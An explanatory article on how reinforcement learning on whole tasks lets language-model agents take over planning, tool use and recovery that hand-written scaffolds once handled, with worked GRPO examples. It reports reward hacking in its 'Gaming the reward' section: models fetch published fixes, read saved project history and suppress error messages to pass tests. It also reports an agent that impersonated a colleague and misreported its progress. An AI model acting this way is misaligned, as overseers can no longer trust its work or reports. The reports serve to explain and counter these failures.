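# How agentic reinforcement learning moves scaffolding into model weights

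## What a scaffold does around a language model

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, acting and then adjusting to the results. Most agents are now built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The rest of the agent is ordinary software called the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, control loop, tools, memory and permissions around the model. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

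Between 2022 and 2024, developers built agents mainly by writing scaffolds, the prompts and programs that told an already trainedween model when to plan, when to search and when to try again, without changing its weights. Since late 2024, they have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks. This training makes the actions from better-scoring attempts more likely, and the trained models make many of these decisions themselves. Anyone who tests an AI system therefore has to ask how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

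### The parts of a scaffold

A bare model takes in text and returns text. It has no memory between calls and no loop to call it again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can output a request to use a tool but needs other software to carry it out. *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 course lecture by Lambert, gives the example of a user who wants to move research papers out of a downloads folder and rename them by date. A model alone can describe how to do that but cannot move or rename the files.

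The scaffold puts text instructions before the user's request. They describe the model's job, the available tools, the information each tool needs and the format for calling one. These descriptions are the model's only connection to its tools.

The control loop is the program that keeps calling the model. Lambert's version takes about a dozen lines of code. The program sends the conversation so far to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the program executes the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Otherwise, it hands the reply to the user and the run ends.

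Tools are functions that the program can run for the model, such as a web search, a calculator or a file editor. The most general is a shell, a command line that can start almost any other program on the computer.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send the history again with every call. That history must fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When it no longer fits, the scaffold can cut parts of it, replace it with a summary (a step called compaction), or store parts elsewhere and retrieve them when needed.

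Permissions determine which of the model's requests the program carries out. The program may let the model read any file but write only in one folder, require a person's approval before deleting anything, or run everything on an isolated machine without internet access. Unlike the other parts of the scaffold, which mostly help the model, permissions restrict what it can do, and they matter however capable the model becomes.

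### ReAct and the loop on paper

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop the form that most later agents follow, in which the model reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. The paper used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with its weights frozen. For questions about facts, the model had three actions. Search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, Lookup returned the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and Finish submitted an answer. In one transcript, the model had to find out whom Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, was named after.

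| Round | Reason | Act | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The song is beside the point; find the source of the name | Search[Milhouse] | A description of the character, with nothing about his name |
| 2 | The page may mention it further down | Lookup[named after] | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | That settles it | Finish[Richard Nixon] | The run ends |

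The reasoning column adds text to the context that the next step can build on, but it changes nothing in the outside world. This transcript is one of six example runs that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand and placed before every new question so that PaLM would continue the pattern. They also capped PaLM's runs at seven rounds (five on a fact-checking task) and wrote a rule for falling back on a different prompting method when a run reached the cap.

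The gains from adding reasoning varied by task. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the best ReAct prompt won 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct scored 27.4%, against 25.7% without reasoning, and reasoning without tools did slightly better than either. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that changes as small as a synonym in the hand-written examples could lower performance in ALFWorld. It traced ReAct's success there to the close resemblance between those examples and the test problems, which would mean that much of the skill came from the people who wrote the examples.

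### Reflexion, AutoGPT and Voyager

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a second loop around the ReAct loop. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, another model call writes a short note on what went wrong, which the actor reads before trying again. The model's weights do not change. In ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a hand-written rule that ended the attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. Memory held the last three notes. The agent solved 130 of 134 games across 12 trials, whereas ReAct alone stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Every retry began by resetting the game, which an agent cannot do with a customer database or someone's inbox.

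The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, worked on it without further human input. The prompt listed twenty commands, from web search to deleting files and starting further agents. It also stated that the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words, and it required replies in a strict format with fields for a plan and for self-criticism. Much of the code parsed those replies. Users soon found AutoGPT repeating the same subtask endlessly.

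*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft through prompting alone. Its curriculum prompted GPT-4 to choose a suitable next task based on what the character carried and what was nearby. GPT-4 then wrote a small program to do the task. The scaffold ran the program, returned any errors to GPT-4, and used another GPT-4 call to check whether the task was complete. After four failed rounds, the scaffold dropped the task and requested another. It saved programs that worked in a skill library and later retrieved the five most relevant to a new task.

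Voyager made iron tools in all three of its runs, after an average of 21 rounds of prompting. AutoGPT needed an average of 135, and ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other three systems to Minecraft themselves, which may have affected the margins. A smaller result, on four tasks new to AutoGPT, is more informative. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own, but completed three of the four tasks at least once when it could use Voyager's skill library.

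### Why long runs failed

Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failed HotpotQA runs. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs that kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues often saw an agent act as though it held an object it had never picked up, and continue for many steps without finding the mistake.

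Longer tasks are more likely to fail because each step adds a chance of error. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, and errors are independent and never repaired, a 20-step run succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The probability falls below 50% at the fourteenth step. McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026) applies this calculation to AutoGPT. Raising reliability to 99% per step lifts the 20-step figure to 82%, so small gains in per-step reliability make much longer tasks feasible. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) generalizes this to any task with a constant chance of failure per unit of length. The success rate then decays exponentially as tasks get longer, just as a radioactive isotope decays over time.

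Recovery changes the sum. Suppose a run on track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a run that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. The chance of being on track after *N* steps is then

*r*/(*r* + *e*) + *e*/(*r* + *e*) × (1 − *e* − *r*)ᴺ

With *e* = 0.05 and no recovery, this gives the same 36% after 20 steps. A one-in-twenty chance of repair per step raises it to 56%, and a one-in-five chance raises it to 80%. The curve also levels off, so with a one-in-five chance of repair the figure is still 80% after 200 steps.

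Real agents can do better or worse than multiplying their success rates on individual steps would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 jobs on simulated web services, using one plain loop with no added planner or retry logic. Excluding chains that no model passed, success fell from 93% on single jobs to 74% on chains of 20. Even so, pass rates on the 20-job chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-job rates. The grading may explain some of that gap. The grader checks only the end result and the earlier jobs that something later depends on, and the median passing run on a 20-job chain needed just 14 calls.

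Errors also cluster. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time straight after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. Of the runs with a mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. One mechanism, described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), is that models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context. This happens in larger models too, though letting a model reason before it answers reduces the effect.

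It is harder to tell whether agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on. By 2026 Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that the risk of failure declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent decline even if the risk within each task never changed, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones.

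*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude, Anthropic's model, to annotate 95 failed runs from six systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. Restoring the agent's earlier state and retrying would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

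### One bug, two agents

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout applies a 10% discount twice, so an order of 100 comes to 81 instead of 90. This makes one of the shop's automatic tests fail.

Suppose an older scripted agent has to fix a bug that produces a wrong total. It first prompts the model for a numbered plan. A retriever then ranks the project's files by similarity to the bug report and pastes the top three, all about the checkout page, into the next prompt. The program uses an editor prompt to get replacement lines in a set format, writes them into the file and runs the tests. The total is still wrong because the invoicing code, which the retriever ranked ninth, applies an extra discount. The program pastes in the error message, requests another edit, and stops after three failures. The model may well have worked out from the error where the bug was, but the script gave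 it no way to request that file.

A trained model with only a shell starts from the same report. It runs the failing test, searches the project for every mention of the discount and finds two places that apply it. It removes the one in the checkout code. The failing test now passes, but this breaks another test, which checks the price shoppers see before they pay. The model restores that code, removes the discount in the invoicing code instead, runs all the tests again and writes a note on what it changed.

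| Decision | Scripted agent | Trained model with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the work | Program | Model |
| Which files to read | Retriever | Model |
| When to run tests | Program, after each edit | Model |
| What to do after a failure | Retry rule | Model |
| When to stop | Tests pass or retries run out | Model, within a limit the program sets |
| Which commands take effect | Program | Program |

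AutoGPT had already left most of these decisions to GPT-4 in 2023, but McAteer attributes its failures to the model not yet being reliable enough to use the loop. McAteer places the turning point in February 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which gave the model a shell and file access and replaced human approval of every change with permission rules.

### Two definitions of an agent

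Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of this shift, put the contrast into symbols. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action, and π_θ is the policy that a model with weights θ has learned. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

where f_pipeline is the hand-written logic, either a workflow or a prompt, that constrains what the model does. The scripted bug-fixer fits this exactly. In a model-native agent, by contrast,

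π_agent ≡ π_θ

so that the agent's policy and the model's policy are the same thing. Sang and colleagues describe planning, tool use and memory as "progressively internalized" in the weights, meaning that training lets the model do without a scaffold part it once needed.

The identity is an idealisation, because some program must still call the model, execute its requests and return the results. Even a short system prompt counts as f_pipeline under the wording of the first definition. The essay *Agents*, for instance, presents a model that looks up weather and traffic as having "No orchestration loop or scaffolding", yet the code printed beside it runs a loop up to a maximum number of turns, searches each reply for a tool request, calls the function and appends its output. Hugging Face's glossary distinguishes the terms, noting that the weights hold part of the policy but behaviour also depends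 on prompts, tools, memory and the loop. A more literal formula for the trained bug-fixer would keep a thin f containing a loop, a shell and permissions, but no script for the order of the work.

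## How reinforcement learning on whole tasks changes the weights

Agentic reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, θ, based on how well the model performs whole tasks. Each attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end of the run, is called a rollout.

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly dealt with single replies. The model read a prompt, wrote one response and received a score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, describe the agentic version as a longer problem, in which the model acts many times, sees only part of its surroundings and changes them by acting. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected total reward,

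J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over the rollouts that the policy π_θ produces. At step t, sₜ is the state of the environment, aₜ is the model's action and R is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With an outcome reward, R is zero at every step before the last.

### One training step

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, published an unusually detailed account of such training in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Coding made up 68% of the training tasks. A typical coding task consists of a project's files on an isolated machine, a description of the desired change and tests that check it. When a task came with a known solution, Xiaomi required the target tests to fail without it and pass with it, consistently across eight reruns. It also had one agent attempt each task four times and another review the attempts to find tests that accepted incorrect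 work or rejected correct work.

At each training step, the program draws 1,568 tasks and has the current model attempt each one 16 times, for a total of about 25,000 attempts, or rollouts. Each rollout uses the same kind of control loop as a finished agent. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so attempts at the same task differ. The program also records those probabilities for later use.

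When a rollout ends, a checker runs the tests and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The training program compares the attempts at each task to determine which to make more likely. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probabilities of the tokens in those attempts, adjusts the weights slightly in response, and copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on small training runs, treats this copying as part of the algorithm because a machine with old weights produces misleading data without any visible error.

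Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this training for the larger of its two models. Generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the model's average score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run.

### Masking what the model did not write

By the end of a rollout, the context contains the model's reasoning and tool requests, along with file contents, test logs and search results from the environment. Only the model's tokens are choices that training can encourage or discourage, so the training program multiplies each token's contribution to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) by a mask, which is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for everything else.

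*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would learn to predict the rows a database returned and so memorise its contents. The tokens the model never chose would also distort the update. The tool outputs stay visible in the context, so the model still learns how to respond to them. In the earlier example of the shop's discount bug, training could make the model more likely to rerun all the tests after an edit, without teaching it to write test logs.

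*Tool-Star* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights to use several tools, and removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1. Earlier experiments with a single tool had different results, and *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

The mask only works if the training program has a record of exactly which tokens the model produced. Scaffolds handle messages, and converting a message back into tokens may not reproduce the original ones, for instance if the software has reformatted a tool request. Fireworks, a company that sells model training and hosting, therefore tells developers in its documentation to record the exact tokens and their probabilities during the rollout. If the scaffold compacts the history or hands work to a subagent, the recorder closes one training segment and starts another. All segments of a rollout keep the same reward.

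### Comparing attempts at the same task

A score of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task was. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt *i* is

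Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the model attempts the discount bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for pass-or-fail rewards with *k* successes in *N* attempts as √(k/N × (1 − k/N)), which is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433 here. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

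| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none in group |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a strong effect on the weights. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. In practice, software adds a tiny number to the denominator, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

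On hard tasks, every attempt in a group often gets the same result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 10% when *p* is 0.25 and 85% when *p* is 0.02. Verma nearly stopped a training run of a model with 32 billion weights because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

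*DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and draws new tasks until the batch is full, and Xiaomi also filters its groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that such filtering discards the hardest tasks and concentrates training on medium-difficulty ones. It proposes adapting the number of attempts to each task so that hard tasks are more likely to produce at least one success.

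### The clipped objective

The advantage sets the direction of each push. A second formula limits its size, because a large change based on one batch can ruin the model. With the mask included, the GRPO objective is

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ mᵢₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β D(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

- G is the number of attempts in the group, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt *i*.
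- oᵢₜ is the token at position *t* of that attempt, hᵢₜ is everything in the context before it, and mᵢₜ is the mask.
- π_old is the policy that produced the attempt, and π_θ is the policy under training. Their ratio ρᵢₜ is 1 before any update and rises as the token becomes more likely.
- The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2.
- D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving.

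If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, the objective rewards raising that probability only up to 0.12 in a successful attempt, and lowering it only down to 0.08 in a failed one. These limits apply to the updates from one batch, so repeated successes over many batches can still make a rare action common.

Researchers have published dozens of variants. Three of the best known change different parts of the formula.

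| Variant | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Drops the division by length and by standard deviation | Dividing by length weakens the penalty per token for long failures; dividing by standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks |
| DAPO | Allows a higher upper limit than lower limit, and discards unanimous groups | A token with a probability of 0.01 could otherwise rise only to 0.012 in one batch |
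| GSPO | Computes one ratio for the whole attempt | Ratios for single tokens can destabilise models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks |

Open recipes combine these changes. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses DAPO's limits and drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Xiaomi starts with much wider limits, 0.2 and 5, and adjusts them during training.

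### How an unwritten procedure emerges

A model can learn a procedure for fixing bugs even though these formulas don't describe one. Random sampling of tokens leads it to try different procedures, and the reward makes those that tend to work more likely.

Suppose the model, before training, searches the whole project for mentions of the discount in only 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 70% of the time and the others 20%, for an overall success rate of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. The attempts that include the search have an average advantage of about (0.70 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.04, and the rest average about −0.12. Each update therefore makes the search a little more likely, even though no one told the model to search and the reward depends only on the tests.

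DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and coding problems (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and the right output format, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

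Training can strengthen a procedure only after the model has happened to try it. A network with random weights would almost never search a project for the right word. Sang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works on language models because earlier training on text has given them enough knowledge to try sensible things.

Researchers disagree about how far beyond that knowledge the training can go. After reinforcement learning, the 2024 DeepSeekMath model's most common answer over many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce, rather than add fundamental ability. That result comes from a small model answering mathematics questions without tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and Xu that tools let a model go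 beyond the limits of reinforcement learning on text alone. Even if training only makes a model more reliable, that matters more for an agent than for a model that gives single answers, because an agent's errors compound over a run.

### Imitation, context distillation and reinforcement learning

The more obvious way to teach a model a procedure is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the training program makes every token that the demonstrator wrote in recorded runs more likely. *DeepSeekMath* shows that imitation and reinforcement learning share one gradient formula, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient. That coefficient is always 1 in imitation, but in GRPO it depends on the advantage and can be negative, so the model also learns from what went wrong.

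Sang and colleagues argue that there is too little data for training by imitation. The internet has many questions with answers, and the theorems or facts behind them, but few complete records of the steps from question to answer. Someone who writes a research report publishes the report and not the searches, dead ends and revisions. Paying experts to record those steps is very expensive, and infeasible for some tasks. Synthetic records are limited to what the models generating them can already do.

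Recorded behaviour also doesn't show what other actions would have caused. A log of clicks shows what people tend to do on a given screen, while an agent that clicks for itself learns what each click causes, including the wrong ones. This matters for recovering from mistakes, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into the situations that a weaker model creates with its own errors. Xiaomi likewise says that the demonstrations for its models trained by imitation may not cover what happens after repeated errors on long tasks.

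Context distillation starts from instructions instead of recordings. The teacher is a model with a helpful prompt in its context, and the student, often the same model, is trained to behave the same way without it. If *c* is the prompt and *h* is the rest of the context, training reduces the difference between the teacher's next-token distribution, π_teacher(· | c, h), and the student's, π_θ(· | h). This can move a scaffold's written advice into the weights quite directly, but it doesn't train the student to outperform the prompted teacher.

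After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi uses a related method for work that is hard to check automatically, such as long game-development projects. The student model writes the next turn, and a specialised teacher model that is given the same history provides a training signal for every token. The student therefore learns in situations it reaches itself, at least within that turn.

| | Imitation | Context distillation | Reinforcement learning |
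|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | People or stronger models | A model with extra instructions | The model's own attempts |
| Signal | Each token of the recording | The teacher's probabilities for each token | The score of the result |
| Main limit | Supply and quality of recordings | What the instructed teacher can do | Some attempts must succeed, and the checker must be right |

Most recipes combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Klear-AgentForge first imitated about 66,000 software-engineering examples that other models had generated, then used reinforcement learning. At that scale, leaving out the examples that failed their tests made a negligible difference, which may mean that imitation mainly taught the model how to work with the tools. Imitating first helps because a model that never succeeds gets no signal from outcome rewards. In one of Verma's first experiments,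 every group of attempts failed for 156 steps and the model learned nothing.

### Credit over hundreds of steps

A rollout in Xiaomi's training averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and basic GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model generates in it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies two errors in this: training reinforces useless steps in successful runs, and it discourages useful steps in runs that fail for some other reason. Over enough rollouts these errors tend to cancel, since useless steps appear in both successes and failures. But as tasks get longer, a single final reward carries less information about each step, so training needs more rollouts to separate the useful steps from the rest.

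Zhang and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved". *Self-Credit* (2026) lists the main approaches. Some researchers train a second model to estimate how promising each intermediate state is, or to grade each step. Others compare attempts that passed through similar states, or use the known answer to judge which steps led to it. Many of these methods need extra rollouts or information that is not available during a task.

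Kuaishou's *Klear-AgentForge* mixes two kinds of training. On tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls, the model gets a reward of 1 whenever its next call matches exactly. This gives frequent feedback, but only where someone already knows the procedure, so it loses some of reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation. On the remaining tasks, the model gets only an outcome reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that small models benefit from rewards that arrive in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler rewards.

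For most coding tasks, Xiaomi refines the credit by having a grading model compare all the attempts and rank those that passed. In the eight-attempt example, both successes start with an advantage of 0.75, because Xiaomi does not divide by the standard deviation here. If the grading model gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.75 and 0.375. Rescaling then restores the original total of 1.5, which raises them to 1.0 and 0.5. The failures keep −0.25. Xiaomi also penalises particular passages, such as malformed tool requests, which get no credit in a successful run and an extra penalty in a failed one.

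To test the grading, Xiaomi trained its smaller model on coding tasks with and without it. Without grading, rollouts quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the gains in pass rate were hard to sustain. The model also increasingly adopted habits that pass tests but make code worse, such as suppressing error messages. With grading, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly stable.

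Scaffolds that split a rollout into segments make it more complicated to compute advantages and normalise the loss. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), each coding rollout produced 2.41 training samples on average. Computing advantages over whole rollouts lowered the best validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%. The score rose to 38.2% only when the developers also changed how they normalised the loss.

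### Slow environments

Mathematics problems need no environment, but an agent may wait minutes for a program to build or a test suite to finish. Rollouts also vary in duration, with averages differing 66-fold across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that in the simplest design, where every machine waits for the slowest rollout, processors sit idle for much of the time.

Developers now run generation and training at the same time on separate machines. When Xiaomi has enough finished rollouts for a batch, it pauses the unfinished ones and resumes them after the update, so different versions of the model may write different parts of one rollout. *Li²SAO* (2026) goes further and updates the weights between the steps of a running agent.

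The drawback is that the model learns partly from the behaviour of its earlier versions. The ratio ρᵢₜ corrects for this as long as the versions stay similar, and Xiaomi drops tokens whose ratio falls outside its limits. Training is also biased towards short tasks, because their rollouts finish first and could fill the batch. To counter this, Xiaomi sets a target number of rollouts for each data source and starts more rollouts for the slow sources.

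### Gaming the reward

The update strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, including cheating. Xiaomi's repair tasks use old versions of public software, so the real fix is often available online. Asked to repair a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the model reasoned that it should check "if there's a more recent fix", then installed a newer version and read the source code. In *Agent Lightning*, agents found the solution in the project's saved history. The tests pass in both cases, so an uncorrected reward would make the shortcut more likely next time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with search tools, where an agent makes the required search but guesses the answer from what it already knows.

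Developers first try to remove the shortcuts. The *Agent Lightning* team disabled Git, the program that stores a project's history, and hid its files. Xiaomi removed later versions from the history, deleted leftover build files and blocked network access to published fixes. It then had an agent search for remaining exploits, fixed them and repeated the process until the agent found none. During training, the grading model sets the reward to zero for any rollout it confirms as cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, but that could still mean hundreds of cases in a step of 25,000 rollouts, and it excludes any cheating the grader missed.

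Attempts to fix sparse rewards can make the reward easier to game. *PBSD* (2026) warns that a rule that rewards intermediate steps may teach an agent to satisfy the rule without making progress. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Xiaomi does use learned graders, but limits their influence. On some coding tasks, it multiplies the test result by the grader's scores for the solution and for the way the agent worked, so an attempt that fails the tests gets zero.

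## Reasoning and tool use, from prompted to trained

Developers used reinforcement learning to train step-by-step reasoning into models in 2024, and trained tool use followed within months. Both had started as prompts and outside programs, so researchers can compare results before and after training. Clean comparisons are rare because a newer system often also starts from a better base model (the network before this training), has more tools, or does more computation while it answers.

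### Prompts that elicited reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight example questions in the prompt, each with a short written solution before its answer. The model then had to answer a new question, such as how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave answers without solutions, but when they included solutions it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. It did not help models with far fewer than 100 billion weights, which wrote fluent but illogical solutions.

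The model seems to have needed the content of its earlier steps to get the later ones right. Extra text before the answer does not explain the gain by itself. Accuracy was about the same as without any reasoning when the prompt led the model to write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation, and also when it led the model to write the solution after the answer.

A program can improve on a single chain by sampling many. *Self-consistency*, the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), draws several chains at random for the same question and returns the most common final answer,

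â = argmaxₐ #{ i : aᵢ = a }

where aᵢ is the final answer of chain *i*. Voting helps when sound reasoning keeps arriving at one answer and mistakes scatter over many. It needs no training, but every extra chain costs as much as the first.

### Tree search by an outside program

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as ReAct, describes a more elaborate scaffold. It tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

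The program prompts GPT-4 to propose several first equations. It then has GPT-4 label each proposal three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. It keeps the five best, requests second equations for each, and repeats the process once. For crosswords, a different version follows the most promising branch and backs up when GPT-4 judges it hopeless.

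| Method, on 100 fairly hard games | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates | 74% |

If each chain had a 4% chance of solving any given game, 100 chains would include at least one correct solution in 98% of games (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 had almost no chance on about half the games, however often it tried. About 60% of the chains made the game unwinnable with their first equation. The tree search did better because it could discard a bad first equation before building on it.

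GPT-4 proposed and judged the candidates here, while the program controlled how many to keep, which to drop and when to go back. People also had to define a step in advance for each task: an equation in the Game of 24, a word in a crossword, a whole plan in a writing task.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught it to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when one isn't working. In Tree of Thoughts, a program outside the model handled changes of approach, whereas o1 makes them itself as it writes. The abandoned attempt stays in its chain of thought.

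OpenAI published little about the training, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives much more detail. Its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition, and is the better evidence because the base model stayed the same throughout. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering, but deliberately didn't advise it to reflect or use a particular method. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

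DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 also let us compare reinforcement learning with imitation. A version trained only to imitate a few thousand readable examples of reasoning scored 59.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and after two more stages the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Imitation alone therefore provides much of what a prompt or a search program used to provide, at least in a model of this size. The base model had also already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

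Longer answers also contributed to the gain. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The effect of this extra computation can't simply be separated from the effect of training, because an untrained model with the same limit would probably not have used the extra tokens well, much as the rows of dots didn't help earlier models.

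OpenAI's comparison of o1 with its earlier model GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum computation at answer time and did not say whether the two models shared a base. OpenAI did report that o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more training and with more computation at answer time.

Models trained to reason still benefited from majority voting, which happens outside the model. On AIME 2024, it added about nine points to the scores of the strongest models.

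| Model | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 samples) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 samples) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 samples) |
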